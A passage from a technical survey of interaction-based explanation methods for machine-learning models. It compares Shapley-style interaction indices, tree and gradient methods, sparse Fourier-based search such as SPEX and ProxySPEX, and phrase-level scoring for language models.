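$$E(\{i\}) = a(\{i\}) - \sum_{R \ni i,\ |R| > 2} \frac{2(|R|-2)}{|R|(|R|+1)}\,a(R)$$

A larger interaction with a positive coefficient therefore raises the scores of the pairs inside it and lowers the scores of its individual features, while a negative coefficient has the opposite effect. The table compares the four indices, with k = 2, on the model that requires all three features and on the three-feature majority function.

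| Index | All three needed: each feature | All three needed: each pair | Majority: each feature | Majority: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

For the majority function, Shapley-Taylor assigns all the credit to pairs of features, while Faith-Shap assigns it all to single features. In both cases the scores add up to 1. Faith-Shap fits the function better, with half the total squared error. It predicts 1/3 for one feature and 2/3 for two, where the true outputs are 0 and 1. Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 for one feature but predicts only 1/3 for two.

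Faith-Shap violates Patel and colleagues' monotonicity on the model that needs all three features. Unmasking a feature in that model never lowers the output and sometimes raises it, yet each feature scores −1/6. The negative scores offset pair scores that are too high for coalitions of two. They make sense as part of the sum, but someone who reads one alone will draw the wrong conclusion about that feature.

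Tsai and colleagues present Faith-Shap as an alternative to adding less natural axioms. But requiring the best fit is also an extra requirement, and the best fit depends on how the coalitions are weighted. With equal weights, the same regression gives a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which satisfies generalised 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. Its scores for groups of size k equal those of the Banzhaf interaction index.

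### The eleven-person game

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game in which eleven people can work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing. In a larger team, each member contributes 1 and each pair costs p through poor cooperation:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S| \le 1 \\ |S| - p\,\binom{|S|}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They argue that a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about −p. We can work out what each index does from the discrete derivative of a pair, which takes only three values. If nobody else is present, it is v(2 people) − 2v(1 person) + v(nobody) = 2 − p, because two people who achieve nothing separately can do the task together. If one other person is present, it is v(3 people) − 2v(2 people) + v(1 person) = (3 − 3p) − 2(2 − p) + 0 = −1 − p. If at least two others are present, it is −p.

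Let w₀ be the weight that an index puts on the case with nobody else present, and w₁ its total weight on the cases with one other person. The weights add up to 1, so the pair score is −p + 2w₀ − w₁.

| Index | w₀ | w₁ | Pair score | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.2 − p | +0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 − p | 0 | −0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.045 | 0.082 | 0.009 − p | −0.091 | −0.191 |
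| Banzhaf interaction | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.014 − p | −0.114 | −0.214 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each pair +0.1 when p = 0.1, although each pair in a team of three or more makes the team less productive. It gives more weight to small sets T, so the jump from nobody to two people outweighs the losses in larger teams. Faith-Shap gives that jump a quarter of the weight that Shapley-Taylor does, and the two exceptional cases nearly cancel.

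Efficiency gives the same numbers. A person alone achieves nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives every individual zero, and the scores of the 55 pairs must add up to the full team's output, 11 − 55p. When p = 0.1, the output is 5.5, or 0.1 per pair. When p = 0.2, it is 0, so every Shapley-Taylor score is zero. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 in both cases. When p = 0.2, its individual scores total 10.5 and its pair scores total −10.5.

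The p = 0.2 case is worse for Shapley-Taylor, whose scores predict 0 for every team, even though a team of six achieves 6 − 15 × 0.2 = 3. Faith-Shap predicts 2.86 for that team. Its only large error is for a person working alone, for whom it predicts 0.95 instead of 0.

Tsai and colleagues chose a game that suits their index, and their intuition about the right answer is disputable. Shapley-Taylor's single scores correctly show that a person alone achieves nothing, and someone who wants to know what each feature does by itself would prefer them. Its pair scores are harder to defend, because they have to account for everything else.

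The indices that put more weight on the smallest teams also get the wrong sign in a second game from the paper, where relatives build wind turbines. Each additional turbine costs less than the one before, so pairs should interact positively. As an exception, a lone builder pays nothing and earns 3 units, more than two builders earn together. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair −0.29 and the Shapley interaction index gives −0.12, while Faith-Shap gives +0.07 and the Banzhaf index +0.09.

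### Whether scores should add up to the output

Tsai and colleagues think efficiency matters because it makes the scores add up to a fixed total. Without it, they argue, scores can become unintuitive, as with the growing totals for the majority function. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), whose software package *shapiq* can compute most of these indices, also call efficiency desirable for machine learning.

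The axiom comes from problems in which people must divide a sum of money with nothing left over. An explanation doesn't divide money, so the axiom needs a different justification. The best one is that the reader asked about the full input. If the scores don't add up to the model's prediction for that input, the reader has no simple way to tell what is missing.

Efficiency is a weak requirement, though, because it constrains the scores at only one coalition besides the empty one, and the eleven-person game has 2,048. In that game, Shapley-Taylor meets the requirement with a list of zeros. Faith-Banzhaf narrowly misses it, predicting −0.24 for the empty team and about 0.15 too little for the full team. For most purposes, small errors on the empty and full teams are better than large errors on all the teams in between.

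Efficiency is therefore useful mainly when the scores also fit the other coalitions well. It matters less when nobody will add up the scores, so an analyst who only wants a list of the strongest pairs can use the Shapley or Banzhaf interaction index, as long as nobody reads the scores as shares of the prediction.

### n-Shapley values and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, repair the total of the Shapley interaction index instead of replacing the index. Their n-Shapley values cover groups of up to n features. The largest groups keep their scores I(S), and the method corrects the scores of the smaller groups each time n increases:

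$$\Phi^n_S = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| = n \\[4pt] \Phi^{n-1}_S + B_{n-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus S,\ |K| = n-|S|} I(S \cup K) & \text{if } |S| < n \end{cases}$$

The B's are the Bernoulli numbers (B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, and so on), the coefficients that keep the total equal to the model's output. For n = 2, the correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the scores of both its members, which is the method that Dhamdhere and colleagues criticised. In "not bad", it changes the single scores from 1 and 0 to −1 and −2, and adding the pair's score of 4 brings the total back to 1.

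On the model that needs three features, 2-Shapley values are the same as Faith-Shap's, −1/6 for each feature and 1/2 for each pair. The two methods differ when an interaction involves four or more features. In the eleven-person game, 2-Shapley values give each person 0.5 and each pair 0.1 − p. With p = 0.1, a team of six achieves 4.5, while 2-Shapley values predict 3, Faith-Shap predicts 4.36 and Shapley-Taylor predicts 1.5.

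As n grows, these values connect Shapley explanations to generalized additive models, which people can read directly. The simplest of these models is a sum of curves, one per feature, and larger versions add terms for two or more features at a time. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a sum of terms with at most n features each, then n-Shapley values recover those terms. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap with k = n recover them too. When n equals the number of features, the scores are the Möbius coefficients, which break any model into a sum of terms that each depend only on their own features. The same function can usually be written as such a sum in many ways, and the value function determines which one the scores recover.

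When we plot the Shapley value of age against age, people of the same age often get different values, because each value includes a share of age's interactions with other features. Bordt and von Luxburg show this for a model that predicts income from ten features. The points are scattered when n = 1 and fall on a single curve when n = 10. They also found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features, so a short list of pair scores would have described it badly.

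Under conditional masking, even an additive model can show interactions. The earlier model that adds two identical features had an interaction of −1, although its formula has no joint term. *InstaSHAP* proves that under conditional masking, Faith-Shap of size k is reliable only if no interactions among more than k features remain, whether they come from the model or from correlated data.

*InstaSHAP* turns this into a practical check by training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original model, or can learn to reproduce its predictions, Shapley values are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Testing whether it can reproduce the predictions seems safer for explaining a particular model, because two equally accurate models can work differently. Additive models often pass on tabular data, but *InstaSHAP* reports a very large gap on image and language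 tasks.

Muschalik and colleagues used a weighted R² to measure how well the scores predicted the outputs for all coalitions. Adding pairs to single-feature scores improved the fit considerably in real applications, but models dominated by interactions among more than two features needed scores for larger groups. Faith-Shap's fit necessarily improved with every increase in k, because Faith-Shap optimises this measure. The fit of Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values did not always improve. Muschalik and colleagues still recommend n-Shapley values as a default because they stay consistent with the Shapley interaction index, and they warn that users can misread the scores if they choose the wrong index for their purpose. Faith-Shap looks like the better default for someone who plans to add scores together to predict the model's behaviour.

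### SHAP interaction values for trees

The version of these scores with the longest history in machine learning software is the case n = 2 for decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) developed them further. They form a square table with a row and a column for every feature. Each pair's score is split equally between its two cells, and the diagonal holds what remains of each feature's SHAP value, called its main effect. For "not bad" the table is

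| | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1 | 2 |
| "bad" | 2 | −2 |

Each row adds up to its word's Shapley value, 1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", and the whole table adds up to the output of 1.

For tree models, the software computes the SHAP values of every feature once with feature j present and once with it absent, then takes the difference, so it doesn't have to go through all the coalitions. The running time grows in proportion to TMLD², where T is the number of trees, M is the number of features, L is the maximum number of leaves per tree and D is the maximum depth.

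The 2018 paper separates the effect of systolic blood pressure from its interactions in this way. The main effects lie close to a single curve, while the interaction with age is strong and accounts for most of the scatter in the original SHAP values. A doctor with only the original values would see that the same blood pressure affected the prediction differently for different patients, but not that age was the main reason.

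SHAP interaction values share the weaknesses of 2-Shapley values. Both methods fold interactions among three or more features into the pair scores and main effects, which can give a main effect the wrong sign. SHAP interaction values also depend on the choice of value function. Sarpong and Commey note that the tree software offers two versions, one based on the paths that training data took through the trees and one based on marginal masking.

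### Integrated Hessians

All of these indices compare outputs with features either masked or unmasked. For models with smooth outputs, such as many neural networks, there is an alternative that moves gradually from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. Integrated Gradients, the single-feature version, adds up the model's sensitivity to feature i along the straight line between the two:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

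Its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so it satisfies its own form of efficiency. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend it to pairs with a method called Integrated Hessians, which works with any differentiable network architecture. The idea is to apply Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives φᵢ, the contribution of feature i, and the second asks how much of φᵢ is due to feature j. For two different features the result is

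$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

The second derivative measures how the effect of one feature changes as the other increases, so it is the smooth counterpart of the discrete derivative. A table of these scores has the same form as the table of SHAP interaction values, and its entries also add up to the difference between the two outputs.

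Integrated Hessians and SHAP interaction values can differ even for very simple models. Take f = x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. The first pass of Integrated Hessians gives each feature x₁x₂/2, and the second divides each of these equally again, so all four cells of the table contain 1/4. The two off-diagonal cells add up to an interaction of 1/2, and each feature gets a main effect of 1/4. SHAP interaction values with the same baseline assign 1 to the pair and 0 to each main effect, which describes the model better because neither input has any effect without the other. A main effect from Integrated Hessians can therefore contain part of an interaction, even when the model has only two features.

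Second derivatives also fail as a measure of interaction in networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network consists of linear pieces, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, however strongly the features interact. One solution is to replace the sharp corner in each unit with a smooth curve before computing the scores. The explanation then describes a slightly different network, so anyone using it has to check that the two networks make similar predictions.

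## Finding interactions among hundreds of features

Ten features form 45 pairs, 100 features form 4,950, and 1,000 features form almost half a million. The number of larger groups grows even faster, and 100 features form about 79 million groups of up to five members. Evaluating all 2^d coalitions of d features is even less feasible, since 2^100 is about 10^30. A 300-word film review is an ordinary input for a language model, and finding the interactions among its words requires working from a tiny sample of coalitions.

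The search is feasible because only a few of the possible interactions have much effect on the output (sparsity), and because when a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups inside it usually do too (hierarchy). SHAP-IQ, the earliest method below, relies on neither property and estimates a score for every group.

### Estimating every score from one sample

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rewrite an average of discrete derivatives as a weighted sum of the outputs themselves:

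$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S|-|T \cap S|}\, m(|T \setminus S|)\, v(T)$$

Here m is the weight that the index gives to a discrete derivative, and this weight depends on how many other features are unmasked. The outputs v(T) are the same for every group S, and only their weights and signs change, so one model call can update the scores of all groups. The older approach of averaging over random feature orders needs many separate calls for each round of updates.

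SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, multiplies the model's output for each coalition by its signed weight, divides by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. If the budget allows, it includes all the smallest and largest coalitions, because there are few of them. The estimates are correct on average and approach the true scores as the sample grows.

The tests on real models used film reviews and photographs with 14 features each, which made it possible to calculate the true scores by running each model on all 16,384 coalitions. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than sampling random orders for the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. For Faith-Shap, solving the regression on the sampled coalitions worked better than SHAP-IQ on the reviews but worse on a synthetic model with 30 features.

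SHAP-IQ's estimates are noisy because each output contains the effects of all the unmasked features, most of which have nothing to do with the group being scored, and these effects cancel out only on average. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) points out that the variance of the estimates grows with the square of the outputs. A later method, KernelSHAP-IQ, fits the scores by weighted regression instead. The paper describes it as accurate but impractical for large inputs, because it needs enough model calls to fit a score for every group. With 100 features, there are 5,050 scores to fit for single features and pairs, and 166,750 if we add groups of three.

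### The Fourier transform of the value function

The methods that exploit sparsity mostly describe v by its Fourier transform. This assigns a coefficient F(T) to every group T, and the coefficients together reproduce all the outputs:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^d}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

The sign depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of members of T. For any group except the empty one, F(T) is half the difference between the average output for coalitions with an even number of members and the average for those with an odd number. For "not bad", the outputs in the order none, "not", "bad" and both are 0, −1, −2 and 1, which gives:

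| Group T | Calculation | F(T) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0 − 1 − 2 + 1) / 4 | −0.5 |
| "not" | (0 + 1 − 2 − 1) / 4 | −0.5 |
| "bad" | (0 − 1 + 2 − 1) / 4 | 0 |
| "not" and "bad" | (0 + 1 + 2 + 1) / 4 | 1 |

The first coefficient is the mean output. To get the output for the full phrase, we reverse the signs of the two single-word coefficients, keep the other two and add all four, which gives −0.5 + 0.5 − 0 + 1 = 1. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) lists formulas for converting the coefficients into the indices from the previous section. For the Banzhaf interaction index, we multiply F(S) by −2 once for each member of S. This gives 1 for "not", 0 for "bad" and, as before, 4 for the pair.

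The Fourier transform is convenient because the squared coefficients, excluding the mean, add up to the variance of the output over all coalitions. In the example, the variance is 0.25 + 0 + 1 = 1.25. The pair accounts for 80% of it and "not" for 20%, which is why the best linear fit to this phrase had an R² of only 0.2. To summarise v with a fixed number of terms, we keep the largest coefficients.

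Möbius coefficients have no such property, and Kang and colleagues warn that they can amplify noise. The Möbius coefficient of a group of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so small errors in the outputs can accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages outputs.

### How strong the evidence for the two regularities is

Two separate research groups have found evidence of sparsity. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found that about 200 Fourier coefficients predicted a model's outputs as well as a much larger set did. The inputs were film reviews of 256 to 512 words and captioned images with 60 to 85 patches and words. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, calculated all the interactions in short multiple-choice questions and could closely reproduce a language model's outputs with the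 strongest 3–5%. That can still be a long list. One of their questions has 13 words and 16,384 possible interactions, so 3% of them is almost 500.

The important groups also tend to be small. Kang and colleagues rarely found any with five or more members, partly because of how they sample. A random mask keeps each feature with probability one half, so a response that requires ten particular words occurs in only one mask in 1,024 and barely affects the variance. Such a response could still determine the output for the full text.

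Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate. They list the groups with the largest coefficients, remove one member at a time from each group, and find the share of the resulting smaller groups that are also on the list. The rate is the average of these shares. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty group, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. The first three count fully, but {1, 3} counts half because {1} is on the list and {3} is not, so the rate is 3.5 / 4 = 87.5%. On samples from the film-review and image-caption tasks, the rate was always above 80%.

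This number may overstate how hierarchical the models are. Single features count fully whenever the mean output is on the list, which raises the rate. The Fourier transform also creates some hierarchy by itself. The earlier model that needs three features has only one Möbius coefficient but eight Fourier coefficients, one for each subset, all of size 1/8. Its subset rate is therefore 100%, although no smaller group of features has any effect on its own. The test also used small models, DistilBERT for the reviews and CLIP for the captions, rather than chat models.

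The result is still useful for designing a search, which only needs the smaller coefficients to help locate the larger ones. It is weaker evidence that models build complicated interactions out of simple ones. Exclusive-or is an exception to the pattern, because its coefficient is −0.5 for the pair and zero for each single feature.

### SPEX

SPEX finds large Fourier coefficients without checking each possible group of features. It uses error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals. Here, the message is the list of features in an important group.

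The method begins with a structured set of 256 masks. The model's outputs for these masks yield 256 sums of Fourier coefficients, with each coefficient in exactly one sum. If only a few coefficients are large, many sums will contain just one large coefficient.

To identify the group a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the masks with some features reversed, so that masked ones become unmasked and vice versa. This flips the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the reversed features. In "not bad", reversing either word alone flips that word's coefficient and the pair's, so a coefficient that flips in both cases must belong to the pair.

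Reversing 100 features one at a time would take 100 repeats. Because the important groups are small, the code needs only a few dozen repeats, and it can tolerate some wrong signs caused by smaller coefficients in the same sum. SPEX does this with three sets of masks. After identifying a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from the sums in every set, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum. It repeats this until it finds no more coefficients.

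The number of model calls is roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log d, where d is the number of features and 5 is the largest group size the code is set up to handle. Butler and colleagues estimate about 20,000 calls for 100 features. Because the number of calls grows with log d, 1,000 features need only one and a half times as many.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets, using DistilBERT and a Llama model with three billion parameters. They measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. On short inputs, SPEX was competitive with methods that go through all groups, and on long inputs its R² was up to 20% higher than that of single-feature methods. For one question with 128 sentences of background text, the strongest group of three that SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. This is encouraging, although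 a model need not use the same sentences as a person.

A modified trolley problem allows a more direct check. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini got the answer wrong 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, then replaced the words with synonyms. Changing "trolley" to "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but changing all four words brought the error rate close to zero.

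This test is valuable because the altered prompts are normal English, unlike masked ones. Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would have been a useful control, because those two words alone might have been enough.

SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse, and 20,000 calls per explanation is a lot for a large model.

### ProxySPEX

ProxySPEX trains a cheaper model to imitate the original on masked inputs, then reads the interactions off the imitation. It works as follows:

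1. Draw random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half.
2. Run the original model on each masked input and record the output.
3. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. This is a sequence of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones.
4. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees.
5. Keep only the largest coefficients, and re-estimate their values by regression if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

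The fourth step needs no further calls to the original model. Suppose a tree reproduces "not bad" by splitting first on "not" and then on "bad". When "not" is masked, the outputs are 0 without "bad" and −2 with it, so half their sum is −1 and half their difference is 1. When "not" is present, the outputs are −1 and 1, so half their sum is 0 and half their difference is −1. We then combine the matching values from the two branches in the same way. Half their sums are −0.5 and 0, which are the coefficients of the empty group and "bad". Half their differences are −0.5 and 1, which are the coefficients of "not" and the pair. For a sequence of trees, we add each group's coefficients across the trees.

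Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they grow one split at a time. A tree usually splits on "not" only if this reduces its error, and it can then fit a different effect for "bad" in each branch. With exclusive-or, neither feature reduces the error on its own, so the tree has no basis for choosing the first split. Consistent with this, Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees did poorly on a synthetic function made of ten random five-feature interactions and no smaller interactions.

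On four real datasets, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX to reach the same R². It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, partly because fitting the trees also takes time. Its R² was about 15–25% higher than that of LASSO, a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. These comparisons used between 2 and 8 times d log₂ d calls, or about 5,000 to 20,000 for a 300-word review.

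Features can also be parts of the model. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of a Llama model as features, switched off random subsets of them, and then used ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. The reduced models answered more history questions correctly than models whose heads were chosen by LASSO or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets.

### ProxySHAP

Thies and colleagues' method, ProxySHAP, addresses two problems they see with ProxySPEX. The computation needed to extract Fourier coefficients can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees, and the resulting scores describe the trees rather than the original model.

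For the first problem, it calculates Shapley, Banzhaf and similar scores directly from the leaves. A coalition reaches a leaf only if it contains certain features and lacks certain others. Each leaf's contribution to a group's score therefore has a simple formula, and the method adds up these contributions. A tree contributes zero to the pair score of two features that never occur on the same path through it. For a given group, the running time is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees.

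For the second problem, ProxySHAP estimates what the trees missed. If v̂ is the function that the trees compute, linearity gives

$$I_v(S) = I_{\hat v}(S) + I_{v-\hat v}(S)$$

The first term is exact. The second term is the score for the trees' errors, and ProxySHAP estimates it with the same kind of weighted average that SHAP-IQ uses. If the trees fit well, the errors are small, so the average is less noisy than it would be for v itself.

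This correction can do more harm than good. For Shapley interactions of size k ≥ 2, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance of such an average is at most proportional to M²d^(k−1)/m, where d is the number of features, m is the number of sampled coalitions and M is the largest absolute value of the function. With 100 features, moving from pairs to groups of three multiplies the bound by 100. The proof does not strictly cover ProxySHAP, because ProxySHAP uses the same coalitions to fit the trees and to correct them, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, and otherwise only when m is much larger than d^(k−1).

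ProxySHAP had the lowest error with both small and large budgets, often by orders of magnitude, in a comparison on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and captioned images. The best methods had previously been ProxySPEX for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones. ProxySHAP also gave better explanations on CLIP, with about 60 to 72 features, but there the correction did not help and made the calculation about ten times slower.

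These results are strong, but the test of ProxySPEX was not neutral, because three of the authors had also developed SHAP-IQ. Many of the tabular models were themselves boosted trees, which other trees can imitate easily, although ProxySHAP also did well on other kinds of model. Above 25 features, the true scores were available only for tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions, so the benchmark does not measure how large the errors are for a language model given hundreds of words.

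A simpler version, which replaces the trees with a linear regression on single features and groups of features, was often competitive and sometimes better. It seems worth trying first when there are few enough features to include every pair.

### What R² on random masks measures

For long texts nobody knows the true scores, so the main evidence for an explanation is its R² on new random masks. This measures how well the explanation predicts outputs that were not used to fit it. A high R² is good evidence that the listed interactions account for most of the variation in the model's output across such masks.

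However, like the Banzhaf index, R² on random masks mainly reflects how the model behaves when about half of the features are masked. An explanation could have an R² close to 1 and still be badly wrong about a complete review. The masked texts are also strange inputs, which raises the difficulties that Hase and colleagues described.

The choice of masks also affects which method scores best. According to Butler and colleagues, SHAP can have a negative R² in this test. This is partly because the methods are designed for different purposes. Shapley values have to add up to the output for the full input, whereas LASSO and ProxySPEX fit the half-masked inputs directly.

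A high R² also does not guarantee accurate scores for every group of features. Converting a Fourier coefficient into a Banzhaf interaction score for five features multiplies the magnitude of the coefficient, and of any error in it, by 32.

Deletion tests reveal more about how the model behaves near the full input. In Butler and colleagues' version, masking the features chosen by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than masking those chosen by single-feature methods. This result and the synonym test are better evidence than R² that the interactions matter for the actual prediction, but they don't show that a person could make sense of 200 of them.

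### Small changes to the prompt

Interactions in language models can also change when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models, including Qwen3, on multiple-choice questions, using five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each question, they calculated Möbius coefficients and a related score for OR relationships by masking the question and answer words in every possible combination. They cite SPEX and ProxySPEX as ways to reduce this computation but don't test them.

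In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" switched a model from the right answer to a wrong one. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across all questions where the answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and only 3–7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Most strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

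Qin and colleagues summarise this by dividing the change in each strong interaction by the average of its two absolute values, then taking the mean. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every interaction reverses its sign. The models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score is equivalent to every strong interaction shrinking to less than a quarter of its original size. Models were more stable if they were larger, were instruction-tuned or had an example question in the prompt. Models that use all their parameters for every word were more stable than those that send each word to a few specialised parts.

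Interactions among many words were the least stable. This may be partly because the study used Möbius coefficients, which can amplify small changes in the outputs more as the group of words grows. Repeating the study with Fourier coefficients would help separate this effect from real changes in how the models combine words. Until then, it seems sensible to recalculate an explanation under several harmless rewordings and trust mainly the interactions that persist.

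## Scoring phrases instead of single words

SPEX and ProxySPEX look for interactions between words anywhere in a text. Other methods consider only phrases of adjacent words. A sentence of n words has n(n+1)/2 such phrases, counting single words and the whole sentence, but 2^n subsets of words. For 20 words, that is 210 phrases and about a million subsets. A 300-word review has 45,150 phrases, but only 1,194 of them have four words or fewer, so a method can score all of these short ones.

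The restriction assumes that words interact mainly with their neighbours. This is plausible for "not bad" and less so for "neither … nor".

### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Chen and colleagues use the restriction to compute Shapley values with fewer model runs. L-Shapley computes a word's ordinary Shapley value within a window of k words on each side and masks everything outside the window. For k = 1, it scores "not" in "It is not heartwarming" using only "is not heartwarming". Scoring a whole text takes 2^(2k) model runs per word, or 4 for k = 1 and 64 for k = 3.

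C-Shapley also leaves out groups with gaps, such as "It not heartwarming":

$$\tilde{\phi}_i = \sum_{U \ni i} \frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}\,\bigl(v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\})\bigr)$$

Here U runs over the contiguous phrases that contain word i and lie within the window. For a phrase in the middle of a text, the fraction is the probability that, in a random order, the other words of U come before i and the two words bordering U come after it. The word alone therefore gets a weight of 1/3, each two-word phrase 1/12 and each three-word phrase 1/30. The number of model runs per word grows only as k².

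Both scores are close to the full Shapley value if distant words carry little extra information. Suppose that once we know some of the words near word i, the words further away tell us almost nothing more about word i, whether or not we also know the model's output. Then L-Shapley's expected error is at most 4ε, where ε measures the remaining dependence. C-Shapley's bound is 6ε, under a similar condition for words that don't touch the phrase. These bounds assume conditional masking, but the experiments replaced masked words with padding, so the bounds do not strictly apply to them.

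Chen and colleagues ran deletion tests in which each method could run the model four times per word. L-Shapley did best for a convolutional network on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat LIME and sampled Shapley values on news articles. For an LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time, C-Shapley did best by a large margin on questions from Yahoo! Answers, while L-Shapley did poorly. Four runs per word allowed C-Shapley to use phrases of up to four words, but limited L-Shapley to one neighboring word on each side. Chen and colleagues suspect that the LSTM relied on longer phrases.

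### Contextual decomposition

L-Shapley and C-Shapley still score single words. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) scores whole phrases in an LSTM without masking anything. Its method, contextual decomposition (CD), tracks a phrase's contribution through the network's calculations.

At each word t, an LSTM updates a memory c and a hidden state h, both lists of numbers:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

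The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists entry by entry. The gates f, i and o have values between 0 and 1 and control how much old memory to keep, how much new content g to add, and how much of the memory to pass on. CD splits the hidden state into h = β + γ, where β comes from the phrase alone and γ involves at least one other word. It splits the memory in the same way. Both parts start at zero, and the method then repeats four steps for each word:

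1. List the inputs to each gate and to g: the current word, the previous β, the previous γ and a constant called the bias.
2. Divide each result among these inputs. The network applies a curve to their sum, so the method averages each input's effect over all the orders in which they could be added, as the Shapley value does. With at most four inputs, this is cheap.
3. Multiply out the products in the memory update. Terms that depend only on the phrase, or on the phrase and a bias, go to the phrase's part of the memory. All other terms go to the remainder.
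4. Divide tanh(c) between the two parts by the same averaging, and multiply both by the full output gate o.

After the last word, the network's final weights turn β into the phrase's score and γ into a score for the remainder. The two scores add up to the model's output before it becomes a probability. CD thus avoids choosing replacement values, but its rules for dividing terms are also a choice.

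To measure negation, Murdoch and colleagues take the score of a phrase such as "not bad" and subtract the scores of "not" and "bad". This is the pairwise interaction described earlier, computed with phrase scores in place of masked outputs.

They tested CD on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which people had labelled the sentiment of each review and of each phrase within it. Their LSTM was 87.2% accurate. They took phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite sentiment to the whole, and measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. CD scored 0.74, a simple gradient method 0.61, leaving the phrase out 0.58, and Integrated Gradients 0.33. CD also separated negations that make a phrase positive, such as "isn't a bad film", from those that make it negative, such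 as "isn't very interesting". The two groups overlapped when they measured negation by leaving words out.

CD may have an advantage partly because it tries to measure what a phrase contributes by itself, and the human labels also describe phrases by themselves. Leaving a word out, by contrast, measures its effect in context. In "used to be my favorite", CD rated "my favorite" as strongly positive, while the other methods rated "favorite" as neutral or negative, and the word's effect in that context may be negative. The labels show whether scores match people's reading of a phrase, which is only indirect evidence about the model.

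### Building a hierarchy from the bottom up

CD can score any phrase, but a reader can't look through all 210 phrases of a 20-word sentence. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, select some of them with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). The method scores every word and puts the highest-scoring ones into a tree. It then tries extending each selected group by one adjacent word, ranks the extensions by how much they raise the group's score, and adds the best ones. It repeats these steps until the tree covers the sentence. Each CD score takes about as much computation as one model run. Singh and colleagues also wrote splitting rules for other layers, so CD works on networks other than LSTMs.

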